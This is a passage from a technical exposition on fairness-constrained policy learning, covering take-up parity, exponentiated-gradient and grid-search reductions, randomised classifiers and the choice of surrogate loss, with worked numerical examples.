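Three of the categories keep their labels and only change weight. The last category's label flips, so the lender trains the classifier to approve people like those in group b who defaulted, with a small weight of 0.2.

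The classifier's inputs do not show who will repay, so its decisions depend on the average penalty at each set of features. According to Zeng and colleagues, for the half of the constraint that covers people who repay, this average is proportional to the probability of repayment given those features. The applicants who look most likely to repay therefore receive most of the adjustment from that half, while the other half mainly affects applicants who look likely to default.

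### Take-up parity

An agency that can only recommend a treatment chooses π, but take-up parity limits the gap in actual take-up, T(π). Rearranging the definition of take-up gives

T(π) = T(0) + π(X)·(T(1) − T(0)).

Let κ(x, a) = E[T(1) − T(0) | X = x, A = a] be the take-up response, which is the average change in take-up that a recommendation causes among people in group a with features x. For the letter that raises enrolment from 10% to 40%, κ is 0.3. When past recommendations were random among people with the same features and group, the analyst can estimate κ by comparing take-up among those who received a recommendation and those who did not.

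Averaging T(π) within group a gives

E[T(π) | A = a] = E[T(0) | A = a] + E[κ(X, A)·π(X) | A = a].

Subtracting the same expression for group b, and converting the group averages into population averages as before, gives the gap in take-up:

c₀ + E[κ(X, A)·(1{A = a}/p_a − 1{A = b}/p_b)·π(X)],

where c₀ = E[T(0) | A = a] − E[T(0) | A = b]. The constant c₀ is the gap that would exist if the agency sent no recommendations at all. It has no effect on the adjusted score, but the policy's own contribution to the gap can be at most ε − c₀. The function w is the one for demographic parity multiplied by κ, and so the adjusted score is

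ψ_λ = ψ − λ·κ(X, A)·(1{A = a}/p_a − 1{A = b}/p_b).

If the agency instead compares each group's take-up with overall take-up, the same steps lead to

ψ_λ = ψ − κ(X, A)·(λ_A/p_A − Σ_u λ_u).

Zhou's appendix omits κ from the last term, but κ appears in both terms in the derivation and in Zhou's result for two groups. Omitting it would change the scores of people who ignore every recommendation, even though recommending the treatment to them cannot affect the gap.

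In Zhou's model, the score averages κ·τ, where τ is the effect of the treatment itself, so the adjusted score for group a averages κ·(τ − λ/p_a). Suppose the groups are equal in size, λ is $200, and two people in group a would each gain $2,000 from a course. A letter raises the first person's chance of enrolling by 30 percentage points and the second person's by 5.

| | κ = 0.30 | κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
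| Original score for sending a letter | $600 | $100 |
| With a demographic-parity penalty | $200 | −$300 |
| With a take-up penalty | $480 | $80 |

Under demographic parity, each letter to group a incurs a $400 penalty, which flips the second person's label. The take-up penalty is $400 per expected enrolment, which comes to $120 and $20 for these two letters, and neither label changes. As long as κ is positive, it affects only the weight, and the label depends on whether the course is worth more than $400 to the person.

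In group b the take-up penalty becomes a subsidy, which also grows with κ. The policy closes the gap by sending letters to the people in group b who respond best. Someone who never reads the agency's letters has κ = 0 and does not benefit from the constraint, however much they would gain from the course. Zhou suggests that agencies with low response rates consider redesigning both their outreach and their targeting.

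For the other two criteria, w requires only group shares, which are easy to estimate, but κ is an effect that the analyst must estimate in much the same way as the score. Zhou gives a doubly robust version. Suppose the agency sent letters to a random half of its clients, and the model predicts enrolment of 40% with a letter and 10% without. A client who received a letter and enrolled then contributes 0.3 + (1 − 0.4)/0.5 = 1.5 in place of κ, and one who received a letter and did not enrol contributes 0.3 − 0.4/0.5 = −0.5. These values average 0.3 when 40% of the clients who received a letter enrol, so the penalty is right on average. It can still have the wrong sign for an individual, which adds noise to already noisy labels.

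### Which criteria have a w

The three criteria above meet Agarwal and colleagues' condition because each compares groups whose membership the policy does not affect. Criteria that do not concern treatment rates can also meet it. Overall accuracy equality, for example, requires decisions to be correct equally often in each group. The expression (1 − Z) + π(X)·(2Z − 1) equals 1 when the decision matches the label and 0 otherwise. Its first term does not depend on π and its second is linear in π, so w is the demographic-parity w multiplied by 2Z − 1.

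Predictive parity fails because it concerns the share of approved people who repay, which is a ratio:

E[Z·π(X) | A = a] / E[π(X) | A = a].

The policy affects both the numerator and the denominator of the repayment rate among approved people. Suppose one policy approves 10 people in group a, of whom 9 repay (90%), and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay (50%). If the lender tosses a coin to choose between the policies, it approves 50 people on average and 27 of them repay, which is 54% and not the 70% halfway between the two rates. The effect of approving a given person on this rate depends on who else the policy approves, so the analyst has no fixed amount to subtract from that person's score.

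Calibration has the same problem. It requires that, among people who receive the same predicted probability, the same share turn out positive in every group, but the classifier determines who receives which prediction.

*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) calls such ratios linear-fractional. They can still become linear if the analyst fixes a common target in advance, as Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, do. Suppose the lender wants at least 75% of approved applicants to repay in each group. Multiplying both sides by the denominator turns this into

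E[(0.75 − Z)·π(X) | A = a] ≤ 0,

which is linear in π. Before multiplying by λ/p_a, approving someone who defaults costs 0.75, and approving someone who repays earns a credit of 0.25. Three repayments cancel one default, as they should with a target of 75%. A second inequality caps the rate from above, and together the two keep every group close to the target.

Predictive parity doesn't specify the target, so Jiang and Dobriban search over a range of targets and solve a separate problem for each. They use the method to adjust the output of an already trained classifier. The inequalities would fit into an adjusted score equally well, but that would require repeating the training for each target.

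### The objection to flipped labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, object to this kind of training. When the fairness penalty is large enough, predicting an example's recorded label correctly increases the learner's loss. They argue that one could see this as training on falsified data, which may be illegal, and cite a 2016 law review article by Barocas and Selbst.

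Their alternative keeps every label and changes only the weights. They assume that unbiased labels exist that satisfy the fairness criterion, and that the recorded labels come from someone who tried to be accurate but was biased. This means the recorded labels are as close as possible to the unbiased ones, given the amount of bias they contain. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For demographic parity, the analyst can then undo the bias by multiplying the odds of a positive label in each group by a constant, e^θ. To do this, the analyst gives positive examples in the group a weight of e^θ/(1 + e^θ) and negative ones a weight of 1/(1 + e^θ).

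If e^θ is 3, positive labels in the group get a weight of 0.75 and negative labels get 0.25. If 40% of the people in the group with the same features have positive labels, those labels make up 0.3/(0.3 + 0.15), or two thirds, of the total weight, and the classifier switches to a positive prediction. The analyst raises θ if the group's rate of positive predictions is too low, lowers it if the rate is too high, and retrains the classifier.

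Jiang and Nachum tested this on five datasets with four fairness criteria each. In 17 of the 20 comparisons, their method violated the criterion less than a Lagrangian method did. For demographic parity on a dataset of US incomes, their method had a violation of 0.004 and an error rate of 16.5%, compared with 0.020 and 20.5% for the Lagrangian method. But the Lagrangian method used a hinge approximation of the constraints, not the reduction to weighted classification, so the results don't show that flipping labels does harm.

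For ordinary classification, leaving the labels unchanged has good theoretical support. Zeng and colleagues prove that resampling the data by group and label, without changing any label, can make the best unconstrained classifier the same as the best fair one. Their proof covers classifiers of any form that can use group membership. Agarwal and colleagues also note that their equalized-odds search can produce the weights used by an earlier reweighting method for demographic parity. In the lender example, this corresponds to adjustments too small to flip any of the four categories.

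Policy learning is different, because reweighting can change a decision only when similar people have different labels. If everyone with certain features has the label "treat", no positive weights will make the classifier leave them untreated. How much the labels disagree depends on the score the analyst chose. In the earlier example, people have an outcome of 3 with treatment and 2 without, and caseworkers treated 20% of them. With inverse-propensity scores, the "treat" labels carry an average weight of 3 per person in the group and the "do not treat" labels an average of 2, so multiplying the "do not treat" weights by more than 1.5 would reverse the decision. With an outcome-model score, all of the labels are "treat" and reweighting can't change the decision. Subtracting a penalty of 1.5 from each score reverses the decision in both cases, because the average score is 1 either way.

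Jiang and Nachum's assumption about bias also fits treatments less well. Person 3's gain of 1 is a real effect, and withholding treatment gives up that gain to narrow the gap in treatment rates. Reweighting in their sense requires that the recorded outcomes misstate how much treatment helps group a. That can happen, for instance if the outcome is a biased supervisor's rating, but a gap in treatment rates is not evidence that the outcomes are wrong.

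Changing a label in policy learning does not falsify anyone's record, because the label is only the sign of a calculated score. The analyst can also avoid labels by giving a cost-sensitive learner the two costs for each person, and the best policy will be the same. This does not settle the legal question, which may depend on the use of group membership in training rather than on the labels. Reweighting does not obviously avoid that problem either. Zeng and colleagues, citing the same article by Barocas and Selbst, warn that methods that alter the data before training, including their own resampling, may conflict with data protection rules.

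## Finding the multipliers and why the answer may be a random mixture

The analyst still has to find the multipliers that keep the gap within its limit with the smallest loss of value. As λ rises from 0, the best policy for the six people changes as follows.

| λ | People treated | Total gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8 | 0 |

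Suppose the agency allows a gap of up to 1/6. Treating persons 1, 2 and 4 breaks this limit. Treating person 5 as well lowers the yield by 2 and removes the gap entirely, which is more than the limit requires. No fixed policy has a gap between 0 and 1/3, because each group has three people. The best fixed policy within the limit yields 8.

The agency can do better by tossing a coin to decide whether to treat person 5. If it treats persons 1, 2 and 4 on heads, and persons 1, 2, 4 and 5 on tails, the average total is 9 and the average gap is exactly 1/6. This is a randomised policy, i.e. a probability distribution over policies from which the agency draws one for each decision.

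No randomised policy within the limit can achieve a total above 9. At λ = 1, the adjusted scores of the people treated add up to at most 8, whichever people the agency chooses. The penalties in that sum come to 6 times the gap, so the true total is at most 8 + 6·gap, which is 9 when the gap is 1/6. The same bound holds for an average over several policies.

But no value of λ selects the even mixture. Just below λ = 1, the classifier leaves person 5 untreated, and just above it the classifier treats them. At λ = 1, person 5's adjusted score is −2 + 2 = 0, so their weight in training is zero and either decision is optimal. Treating them with probability 0.1 is therefore as good as treating them with probability 0.9, even though 0.1 produces a gap of 0.3, which breaks the limit, and 0.9 stays within it. The analyst can use λ to find which policies to mix, but the limit on the gap determines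 the proportions.

The mixture satisfies the limit only on average. If the agency tossed one coin for the whole population, the gap would be either 1/3 or 0. Drawing separately for each person works better in a large population, where about half of the people like person 5 receive treatment and the gap is close to 1/6.

### A game between policies and prices

Agarwal and colleagues find the prices and the mixture together by treating the search as a zero-sum game. Let Q be a randomised policy and let v_k(Q) be the amount by which it exceeds limit k on average, which is negative when Q stays within the limit. One player chooses Q to make

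L(Q, λ) = V(Q) − Σ λ_k·v_k(Q)

as large as possible. The other player sets the prices λ_k ≥ 0 to make it as small as possible. (Agarwal and colleagues minimise classification error instead of maximising policy value, so their signs are reversed.)

The multiplier player does best by setting a high multiplier on any limit that Q exceeds and a multiplier of zero on the others. If the multipliers can grow without bound, the penalty for any violation can outweigh whatever the policy player gains from it, so the policy player has to respect every limit. In equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their choice alone.

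If the policy player had to use a fixed policy, the order of moves would matter. If the policy player moved first, they could get only 8, because the price player would penalise any policy that broke the limit. If the price player moved first, their best choice would be λ = 1. The policy player could then get 9 by treating persons 1, 2, 4 and 5, which gives a total of 8 plus a credit of 1 for staying below the limit. With randomised policies, the policy player can get 9 in either order. Agarwal and colleagues rely on the general version of this result, which holds because L is linear in both Q and λ.

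### Exponentiated gradient, round by round

To find the equilibrium, Agarwal and colleagues have the two players play the game repeatedly, a scheme that goes back to Freund and Schapire in 1996. The analyst chooses a cap B on the sum of the multipliers, a step size η and a tolerance ν. Each constraint k has a running tally θ_k that starts at zero. Round t then goes as follows.

1. Set the prices: λ_k = B·exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(θ_j)). The 1 in the denominator stands for the part of B that the price player leaves unspent.
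2. Compute the adjusted scores at these prices and train a weighted classifier on them. The result is the policy π_t.
3. Average the rounds so far. The mixture Q_t gives equal probability to π_1, …, π_t, and λ̄_t is the mean of all the prices so far.
4. Calculate how much each player could gain by switching while the other kept to their average. If neither could gain more than ν, stop and return Q_t.
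5. Otherwise, add η·v_k(π_t) to each tally θ_k, and start the next round.

The update raises the tally of every limit that the latest policy exceeded and lowers the others. Because each multiplier depends on the exponential of its tally, a limit that policies keep exceeding soon accounts for most of B, the maximum sum of the multipliers.

In step 4, the price player's best response to the mixture is easy to find. It sets all prices to zero if the mixture satisfies every limit, and otherwise puts all of B on the limit that the mixture exceeds most. Finding the policy player's best response to the average prices requires training a second classifier, so a round can require two training runs.

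Here are the first six rounds for the six people, with the gap limited to 1/6 in both directions, B = 3 and η = 1. The net multiplier is the multiplier that penalises favouring group a minus the one that penalises favouring group b.

| Round | Net price | People treated | Total gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 11 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8 | 0 |
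| 4 | 1.05 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1, 2, 4 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8 | 0 |

The multiplier overshoots, drifts down past 1 and jumps up again. None of the six policies has a gap of 1/6, but a mixture that picks each with equal probability does, and its average total is 8.83. This total is below 9 because the mixture still picks the unconstrained policy from round 1 with probability 1/6, which shrinks as the rounds continue.

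The stopping test bounds the answer. At the two averages, L is 9.75 after multiplying by six to match the totals in the table. The multiplier player could lower it to 8.83 by setting both multipliers to zero, since the mixture satisfies both limits. The policy player could raise it to 9.98 by treating persons 1, 2 and 4. The equilibrium value of 9 lies between these two. The multiplier player could gain 0.15 per person and the policy player 0.04, so with ν = 0.1 the algorithm would continue. Most of the remaining error comes from the limit on favouring group b, whose average multiplier is still 0.46 even though no policy so far has come near breaking that limit.

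The averages approach an equilibrium even though the individual rounds do not. Define the price player's regret as the amount by which the prices actually charged did worse, per round, than the best fixed prices would have done in hindsight. Then

average of L(π_t, λ_t) ≤ min over λ of L(Q_t, λ) + regret.

Each π_t was the best response to that round's prices, so no other policy would have done better on average:

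average of L(π_t, λ_t) ≥ max over Q of L(Q, λ̄_t).

Together, these inequalities show that neither player can gain more than the regret by switching strategies. The regret of exponentiated gradient, the update rule used here, becomes small over many rounds if the step size is small.

### The price cap

The cap B has to be large enough to enforce the constraint. If B were 0.8 in the example, the net multiplier could never reach 1, so no round would produce the policy that treats person 5. Every policy the rounds did produce, and any mixture of them, would have a gap of at least 1/3.

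When the algorithm stops, the value of the mixture on the training data is at most 2ν below that of the best policy within the limits. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the mixture exceeds each limit by at most

(1 + 2ν)/B.

A violation of size x lets the multiplier player add a penalty of B·x. The policy player would accept that penalty only if breaking the limit improved the objective by about as much. An error rate can improve by at most 1, so x can be at most about 1/B. With B = 10 and ν = 0.1, the gap can exceed its limit by at most 12 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee.

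In policy learning, the 1 in the formula becomes the largest possible difference in value between two policies, and B and ν are in the units of the outcome. If that difference is $5,000, guaranteeing a violation of at most two percentage points requires a B of roughly $250,000. The formula is pessimistic because it must hold even for the steepest possible trade-off between value and fairness. If the equilibrium multipliers add up to Λ, which is below B, the same argument gives a violation of at most 2ν/(B − Λ). In the six-person example, Λ is 1 and B is 3, so the violation is at most ν.

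### How many rounds it takes

After t rounds, the most that either player can gain by switching is at most

B·log(K + 1)/(η·t) + η·ρ²·B.

Here K is the number of constraints, log is the natural logarithm, and ρ is the furthest that any single policy can be from any limit, on either side. The first term shrinks as the rounds go on. The second does not, so a large step size leaves a permanent error. Agarwal and colleagues set η = ν/(2ρ²B), which makes the second term ν/2. The first term then also falls to ν/2 after

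4ρ²B²·log(K + 1)/ν²

rounds, by which point the algorithm must have stopped.

For demographic parity with two groups, K = 4 (two limits per group), and Agarwal and colleagues use ρ ≤ 2. With B = 10 and ν = 0.1, the bound is

4 × 4 × 100 × 1.609 / 0.01 ≈ 257,500 rounds.

The value of 2 for ρ allows for very loose limits. A group's rate can differ from the overall rate by at most 1, so with a limit of 0.01, ρ is at most 1.01 and the bound falls to about 65,700 rounds. That is still far too many to run in practice, because each round requires training a classifier.

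Fairlearn 0.12 runs for at most 50 rounds by default. The theory guarantees almost nothing after so few rounds. Even with the best step size for 50 rounds and ρ = 2, the bound on what a player can gain is about 7.2, while an error rate can't exceed 1. But this bound is for the worst case, and the stopping test measures how far the players actually are from equilibrium. In the notebook *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn*, the algorithm finished after training 29 classifiers, with a limit of 50, and the result was 83.4% accurate on test data.

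Fairlearn also speeds up the search by solving a small optimisation problem after each round to find the best mixture of all the classifiers trained so far, instead of giving them equal probability. In the six-person example, all three useful policies have appeared by round 5, so this step would find the even mixture and its total of 9 then, without waiting for the unconstrained policy's share to shrink.

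Fairlearn's default tolerance depends on how precisely the data can measure classification error, since a more exact equilibrium would only fit noise. The method's limitations, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, include slow convergence, sensitivity to the step size and tolerance, and the computation needed for repeated training. The stopping test also assumes that each trained classifier is the best response. Ordinary software minimises a surrogate loss and may not find the best response, so the measured distance from equilibrium can be too small.

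### Grid search

With few constraints, the analyst can train one classifier at each point on a grid of multiplier values, instead of solving the game, and keep the one with the best balance of value and fairness. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this for agencies that want a fixed policy and will accept a lower value or a modest violation in return. For demographic parity between two groups, the grid has one dimension, so trying 20 values takes 20 training runs.

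The user gives Fairlearn's *grid search* the number of multipliers and the largest one to try. The search then selects the classifier with the smallest weighted sum of error and constraint violation. Because the violation is only one term in that sum, the chosen classifier can exceed the limit if it is accurate enough.

For the six people with a limit of 1/6, a grid search finds the fixed policies with totals of 11, 10 and 8, and the analyst has to settle for 8. A grid search can also miss good fixed policies. Suppose the software cannot represent the policy that treats only persons 1, 2 and 4, and the agency allows a gap of 1/3. The best remaining policy treats everyone except person 6, for a total of 9 and a gap of 1/3. With a multiplier of λ, its adjusted total is 9 − 2λ. The unconstrained policy has 11 − 4λ, which is higher when λ is below 1, and the policy with no gap has 8, which is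 higher when λ is above 0.5. At least one of the two therefore has a higher adjusted total at every λ, so even an infinitely fine grid would never return the policy with a total of 9, and the analyst would end up with 8. An even mixture of the unconstrained policy and the policy with no gap has a total of 9.5 and a gap of 1/3.

In tests on four datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but its results on the test data were very close to those of exponentiated gradient. So for two groups, the simpler method may work almost as well in practice.

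With more groups, the grid quickly becomes too large. G groups require G − 1 dimensions for demographic parity and twice as many for equalized odds with two labels. Agarwal and colleagues faced this problem when they divided a dataset on US incomes into four groups by gender and race. With 20 values per dimension, demographic parity would take 8,000 training runs and equalized odds 64 million. Exponentiated gradient handles additional groups much better because its bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. Going from two groups to four raises the bound for demographic parity by 37%.

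### Very many subgroups

A policy can satisfy demographic parity for several attributes separately and still exclude people with a particular combination of them. Suppose an agency has equal numbers of native men, native women, foreign men and foreign women, and offers a course to all native men and foreign women. Men, women, natives and foreigners all have a treatment rate of 50%, but no native woman or foreign man gets an offer.

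The agency could set a limit for every combination. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and the bound on the number of rounds would be less than five times the bound for two groups. But the algorithm has to check every combination in each round, and the number of subgroups is unlimited if they can be defined by arbitrary cut-offs in age or income.

Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu addressed this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), using the same kind of game. The best response of the player who sets the multipliers is to put all the allowed weight on the most violated constraint, so the algorithm only has to find that one. They train a second classifier to search for the subgroup that the current mixture treats most unequally, instead of going through a list. The learner then adjusts its scores for that subgroup, and the search starts again. Their method also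 returns a randomised classifier.

Software for both approaches is available, but its documentation doesn't always make clear which combinations of sensitive attributes it can handle. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 20 implementations of fairness methods. They found no clear statement of this for Fairlearn's reductions or for the versions of exponentiated gradient, grid search and the subgroup method in IBM's AIF360 toolkit.

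### Deciding by lot

Agencies may find a randomised policy hard to defend. Two people with identical records can get different decisions, and so can one person who applies twice. Fairlearn warns users that repeated predictions for the same data may differ, and Fairlearn's *Mitigations* defends this by saying that many definitions of fairness require randomisation. Fairlearn gives users access to the probabilities, so an agency can at least publish them.

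Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, object that randomisation makes decisions harder to explain and requires storing a growing collection of models. The storage problem is worst for large neural networks. Agencies often prefer short decision rules, and explaining the random choice among them is likely to be harder than storing them.

One response is to convert the mixture into a fixed rule that behaves almost the same way. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) compares several ways to do this and proves upper and lower bounds on how closely a fixed classifier can match a randomised one. One method replaces the random draw with a hash function, which turns a person's features into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same features. Someone who applies twice with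 the same record then gets the same answer.

Hashing works only if people's features differ enough. If a tenth of the population has identical features and the mixture treats each of them with probability one half, a fixed rule has to treat all of them or none. Its overall treatment rate will be off by five percentage points, whatever hash function it uses.

The method also does nothing to ensure that similar people get similar decisions. Two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar have unrelated hash numbers, so one may get a loan and the other not. Cotter and colleagues acknowledged this. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) noted that in one of their experiments, dividing people into more bins improved group fairness but made the decisions less orderly. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) examines whether a fixed rule can match the mixture's overall rates and also treat similar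 people alike. Such a rule would be harder to game, because a trivial change to an application would rarely change the outcome.

Keeping only the last policy that the algorithm produced would be simpler, but its gap would depend on when the analyst stopped. In the six rounds above, the last policy has a gap of 0 if the analyst stops after round 4 or 6, and 1/3 after round 5. Elenter and colleagues observed the same kind of oscillation with dual ascent, a related method that adds η·v_k to each multiplier and resets negative multipliers to zero. In one run with several fairness constraints, the model violated at least one of them in 85% of the iterations after its accuracy had settled.

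These violations can be small, however. Elenter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data on US defendants, and required its predictions to change little when they altered a person's recorded gender or race. The last network was about as accurate as a random draw from the whole sequence and satisfied the constraints about as well. When they increased the network's capacity, the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten.

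One theorem compares the trained model with the best function in a much larger class, assuming that the model can approximate every function in that class to within some error. Any model that is optimal at the equilibrium multipliers then has nearly the same constraint values as the best function, and the difference is at most proportional to the square root of the approximation error. The bound is looser when the constraints are strict, because strict constraints have large multipliers.

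The theorem requires convex and smooth losses, and a strongly convex objective. Weighted classification error with yes-or-no decisions does not meet these conditions, so the theorem does not cover the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues. A flexible class of policies is not enough on its own to remove the benefit of randomizing. In the example with six people, the agency can already choose any subset, yet the coin toss still raises the total from 8 to 9.

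Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) extends dual ascent to constraints that must hold exactly, such as a gap of zero, and notes that some of the models that are optimal at the final multipliers can violate the constraints. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) gives a guarantee for drawing at random from the sequence of models. To save time, its experiments update the multipliers once per pass through the data instead of waiting for training to finish. The guarantee no longer applies in that case, but the results were good.

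An agency can often avoid the lottery if people differ enough. Suppose each of the six people stands for 1,000 people, and the scores of those like person 5 are spread evenly between −3 and −1 instead of all being −2. At λ = 1, their adjusted scores run from −1 to 1, so the best policy treats the half with the smallest losses. The gap is again 1/6. The total per six people is 9.25, which is better than the coin toss because the policy chooses whom to treat instead of leaving it to chance. A single value of λ selects this policy, and almost nobody has an adjusted score of exactly zero. But the agency's records must distinguish these people. If it knows only their age bracket and level of schooling, they look identical, and it has to choose between the coin toss and a policy with a total of 8.

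## Replacing the zero-one loss with logistic or hinge loss

Every round of the game requires the policy with the smallest weighted error, and that error has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Ordinary software therefore minimises a surrogate loss, most often the logistic loss. With s = 1 when ψ is positive and s = −1 when it is negative, Bennett and Kallus write the weighted version as

|ψ|·[2·log(1 + exp(g)) − (s + 1)·g].

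For a positive score the bracket equals 2·log(1 + exp(−g)), and for a negative score it equals 2·log(1 + exp(g)). In both cases the loss falls smoothly as g moves towards the correct sign. It is also convex in g, so if g is linear in its parameters, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The weighted hinge loss, |ψ|·max(0, 1 − s·g), is convex too. It falls linearly and reaches zero once g has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

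### The minimiser has the sign of the effect

Consider everyone with features x. Let m₊ be the mean positive part of their scores, E[max(ψ, 0) | X = x], and m₋ the mean negative part, E[max(−ψ, 0) | X = x]. The difference m₊ − m₋ is the average score, which is the treatment effect τ(x). The expected logistic loss at x is

2·m₊·log(1 + exp(−g)) + 2·m₋·log(1 + exp(g)).

Its slope in g is 2·(m₊ + m₋)·σ(g) − 2·m₊, where σ(g) = exp(g)/(1 + exp(g)). The slope is zero when σ(g) = m₊/(m₊ + m₋), so the minimiser is

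g(x) = log(m₊/m₋).

This is positive exactly when m₊ is larger than m₋, that is, when treatment helps people with features x on average. If the classifier can represent any function, minimising the logistic loss therefore gives the best unconstrained policy.

In the earlier example where treatment helps everyone by 1, the inverse-propensity scores are 15 for the 20% whom caseworkers treated and −2.5 for the rest, so m₊ is 3 and m₋ is 2. The minimiser is log(1.5), about 0.41, so the classifier correctly treats everyone.

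The size of g does not measure the size of the effect. If noisier outcomes raised m₊ to 30 and m₋ to 29, the effect would still be 1 but g would fall to 0.03. If the scores contain no noise, as with the six people, either m₊ or m₋ is zero, and the loss keeps falling as g grows without limit. Software then stops at a finite value only because it penalizes large parameters or caps the number of iterations.

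The same argument holds for any score, so at any fixed λ the adjusted score ψ_λ can replace ψ. The minimiser then has the sign of E[ψ_λ | X = x], which is the effect minus the average penalty at x. The analyst has to subtract the penalty before training because g is on a different scale. With a penalty of 0.5, the scores in the example become 14.5 and −3, m₊ is 2.9 and m₋ is 2.4. The new g is 0.19, so the classifier still treats everyone, which is correct because the effect of 1 exceeds the penalty. Subtracting 0.5 from the old g of 0.41 would have given −0.09 and treated nobody.

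### Classification calibration

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe gave the general condition for this kind of result in 2006. Let q = m₊/(m₊ + m₋) be the positive scores' share of the total weight at x. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every q other than one half, the lowest expected loss with the wrong sign of g is strictly higher than the lowest with the right sign. A convex loss in s·g is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative derivative. Logistic and hinge loss both satisfy this condition.

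The original condition is for unweighted labels, where q is the probability of a positive label. Kitagawa and colleagues show that it carries over essentially unchanged to weighted labels, because a weighted problem is equivalent to an unweighted one in a population where people with features x appear in proportion to their average weight and have a positive label with probability q. In the example, q is 0.6, although only 20% of the actual labels are positive.

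Calibration guarantees the right sign at the minimum, but a classifier close to the minimum can still lose a lot of value. Suppose m₊ is 1.1 and m₋ is 1.0, so treatment is worth 0.1. A classifier with g just below zero treats nobody and loses the whole 0.1. Its hinge loss is 0.1 above the minimum, but its logistic loss is only about 0.005 above. When the class of functions contains an unconstrained minimiser of the loss, the general bounds are

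lost value ≤ excess hinge loss,

lost value ≤ √(E|ψ| × excess logistic loss).

The February 2020 preprint by Bennett and Kallus also states a bound of the first kind for logistic loss, but the example above is a counterexample. The difference matters most for people whose adjusted scores average close to zero. At the equilibrium multipliers, their treatment determines the gap, yet the logistic loss is nearly the same whether or not they are treated.

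### How a restricted class goes wrong

Agencies often want a simple rule, and such a rule can't set g separately at each x. Suppose g = θx and there are two people, one with x = 1 and a score of 3, the other with x = 10 and a score of −1. Both values of x are positive, so the policy treats either both people or neither. Treating both gives a total score of 2, so θ should be positive.

The logistic loss is smallest at θ ≈ −0.16, where the policy treats nobody. Its slope at θ = 0 is proportional to −(3·1 − 1·10) = 7, so lowering θ reduces the loss. The second person has a small score but outweighs the first, because x = 10 makes g ten times as sensitive to θ for the second person. The policy that minimizes the hinge loss also treats nobody, since the loss equals 4 + 7θ between θ = −0.1 and θ = 1 and is smallest at θ = −0.1.

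The best unconstrained policy treats only the first person, and no value of θ produces it. The class is therefore not correctly specified, and the argument from the minimiser no longer applies. Adding an intercept to g would fix this example, because the line could then separate the two people. In the published version of their paper, Bennett and Kallus warn that it may be unreasonable to expect correct specification from simple classes such as linear policies, and that without it the surrogate can lead to systematically wrong decisions. They consider the assumption more plausible for flexible neural networks.

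### Hinge loss under a restriction on who is treated

In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Kitagawa and colleagues ask which surrogates remain reliable without correct specification. They first restrict only the set of people the policy treats. The function g may take any values between −1 and 1, provided that the region where g ≥ 0 is a permitted set. A fairness or interpretability requirement can take this form. Such a requirement is unrelated to how treatment effects vary, so there is little reason to expect the permitted sets to include the best unconstrained set. A calibrated loss achieves the unconstrained optimum if and only if the permitted sets include that set.

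When they don't, the classifier has to get some people's decisions wrong, and the loss has to penalize those mistakes correctly. For people with a given q, the penalty is the lowest expected loss when g has the wrong sign minus the lowest when it has the right sign. These are the penalties per unit of weight when g can take any value.

| Loss | Price at q = 0.9 | Price at q = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
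| Zero-one | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Hinge | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Logistic | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18 |
| Exponential | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Quadratic | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |

Kitagawa and colleagues prove that a calibrated loss ranks every pair of treated sets correctly in every population if and only if its penalties for wrong decisions are proportional to those of the zero-one loss. Of the common convex surrogates, only the hinge loss meets this condition. The others give too much weight to people whose scores mostly agree in sign.

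Their proof constructs a population in which minimizing two losses leads to different policies. For example, suppose q is 0.9 for some people and 0.4 for the rest, both groups have the same average weight, and the policy must treat everyone or nobody. Treating everyone is right only if the group with q = 0.9 makes up more than 20% of the population. With logistic loss, the classifier treats everyone once that share reaches about 5%.

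Their numerical example concerns a monotone rule. If such a rule treats one person, it must also treat everyone with the same or a higher x. The scores below, all +1 or −1, reproduce the example's pattern.

| x | People | Positive scores | Negative scores | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 50 | 15 | 35 | −20 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 12 |

The best unconstrained policy treats people with x = 0 and x = 2, for a total value of 28, but it is not monotone. The best monotone policy treats only those with x = 2, for a total of 12. Treating everyone gives 8. The lowest logistic loss is 119 for treating everyone and 125 for treating only x = 2, so a classifier trained with logistic loss treats everyone. The lowest hinge loss is 72 for treating everyone and 68 for treating only x = 2, which ranks the two policies correctly, and the difference of 4 equals the difference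 in their value.

### When hinge loss is not enough

This result is hard to use directly because the search over g is not convex, even though the loss is. Averaging two functions whose treated sets are permitted can produce one whose treated set is not. To make the search convex, the analyst has to restrict the form of g further, and under some restrictions minimizing the hinge loss no longer guarantees the best permitted policy.

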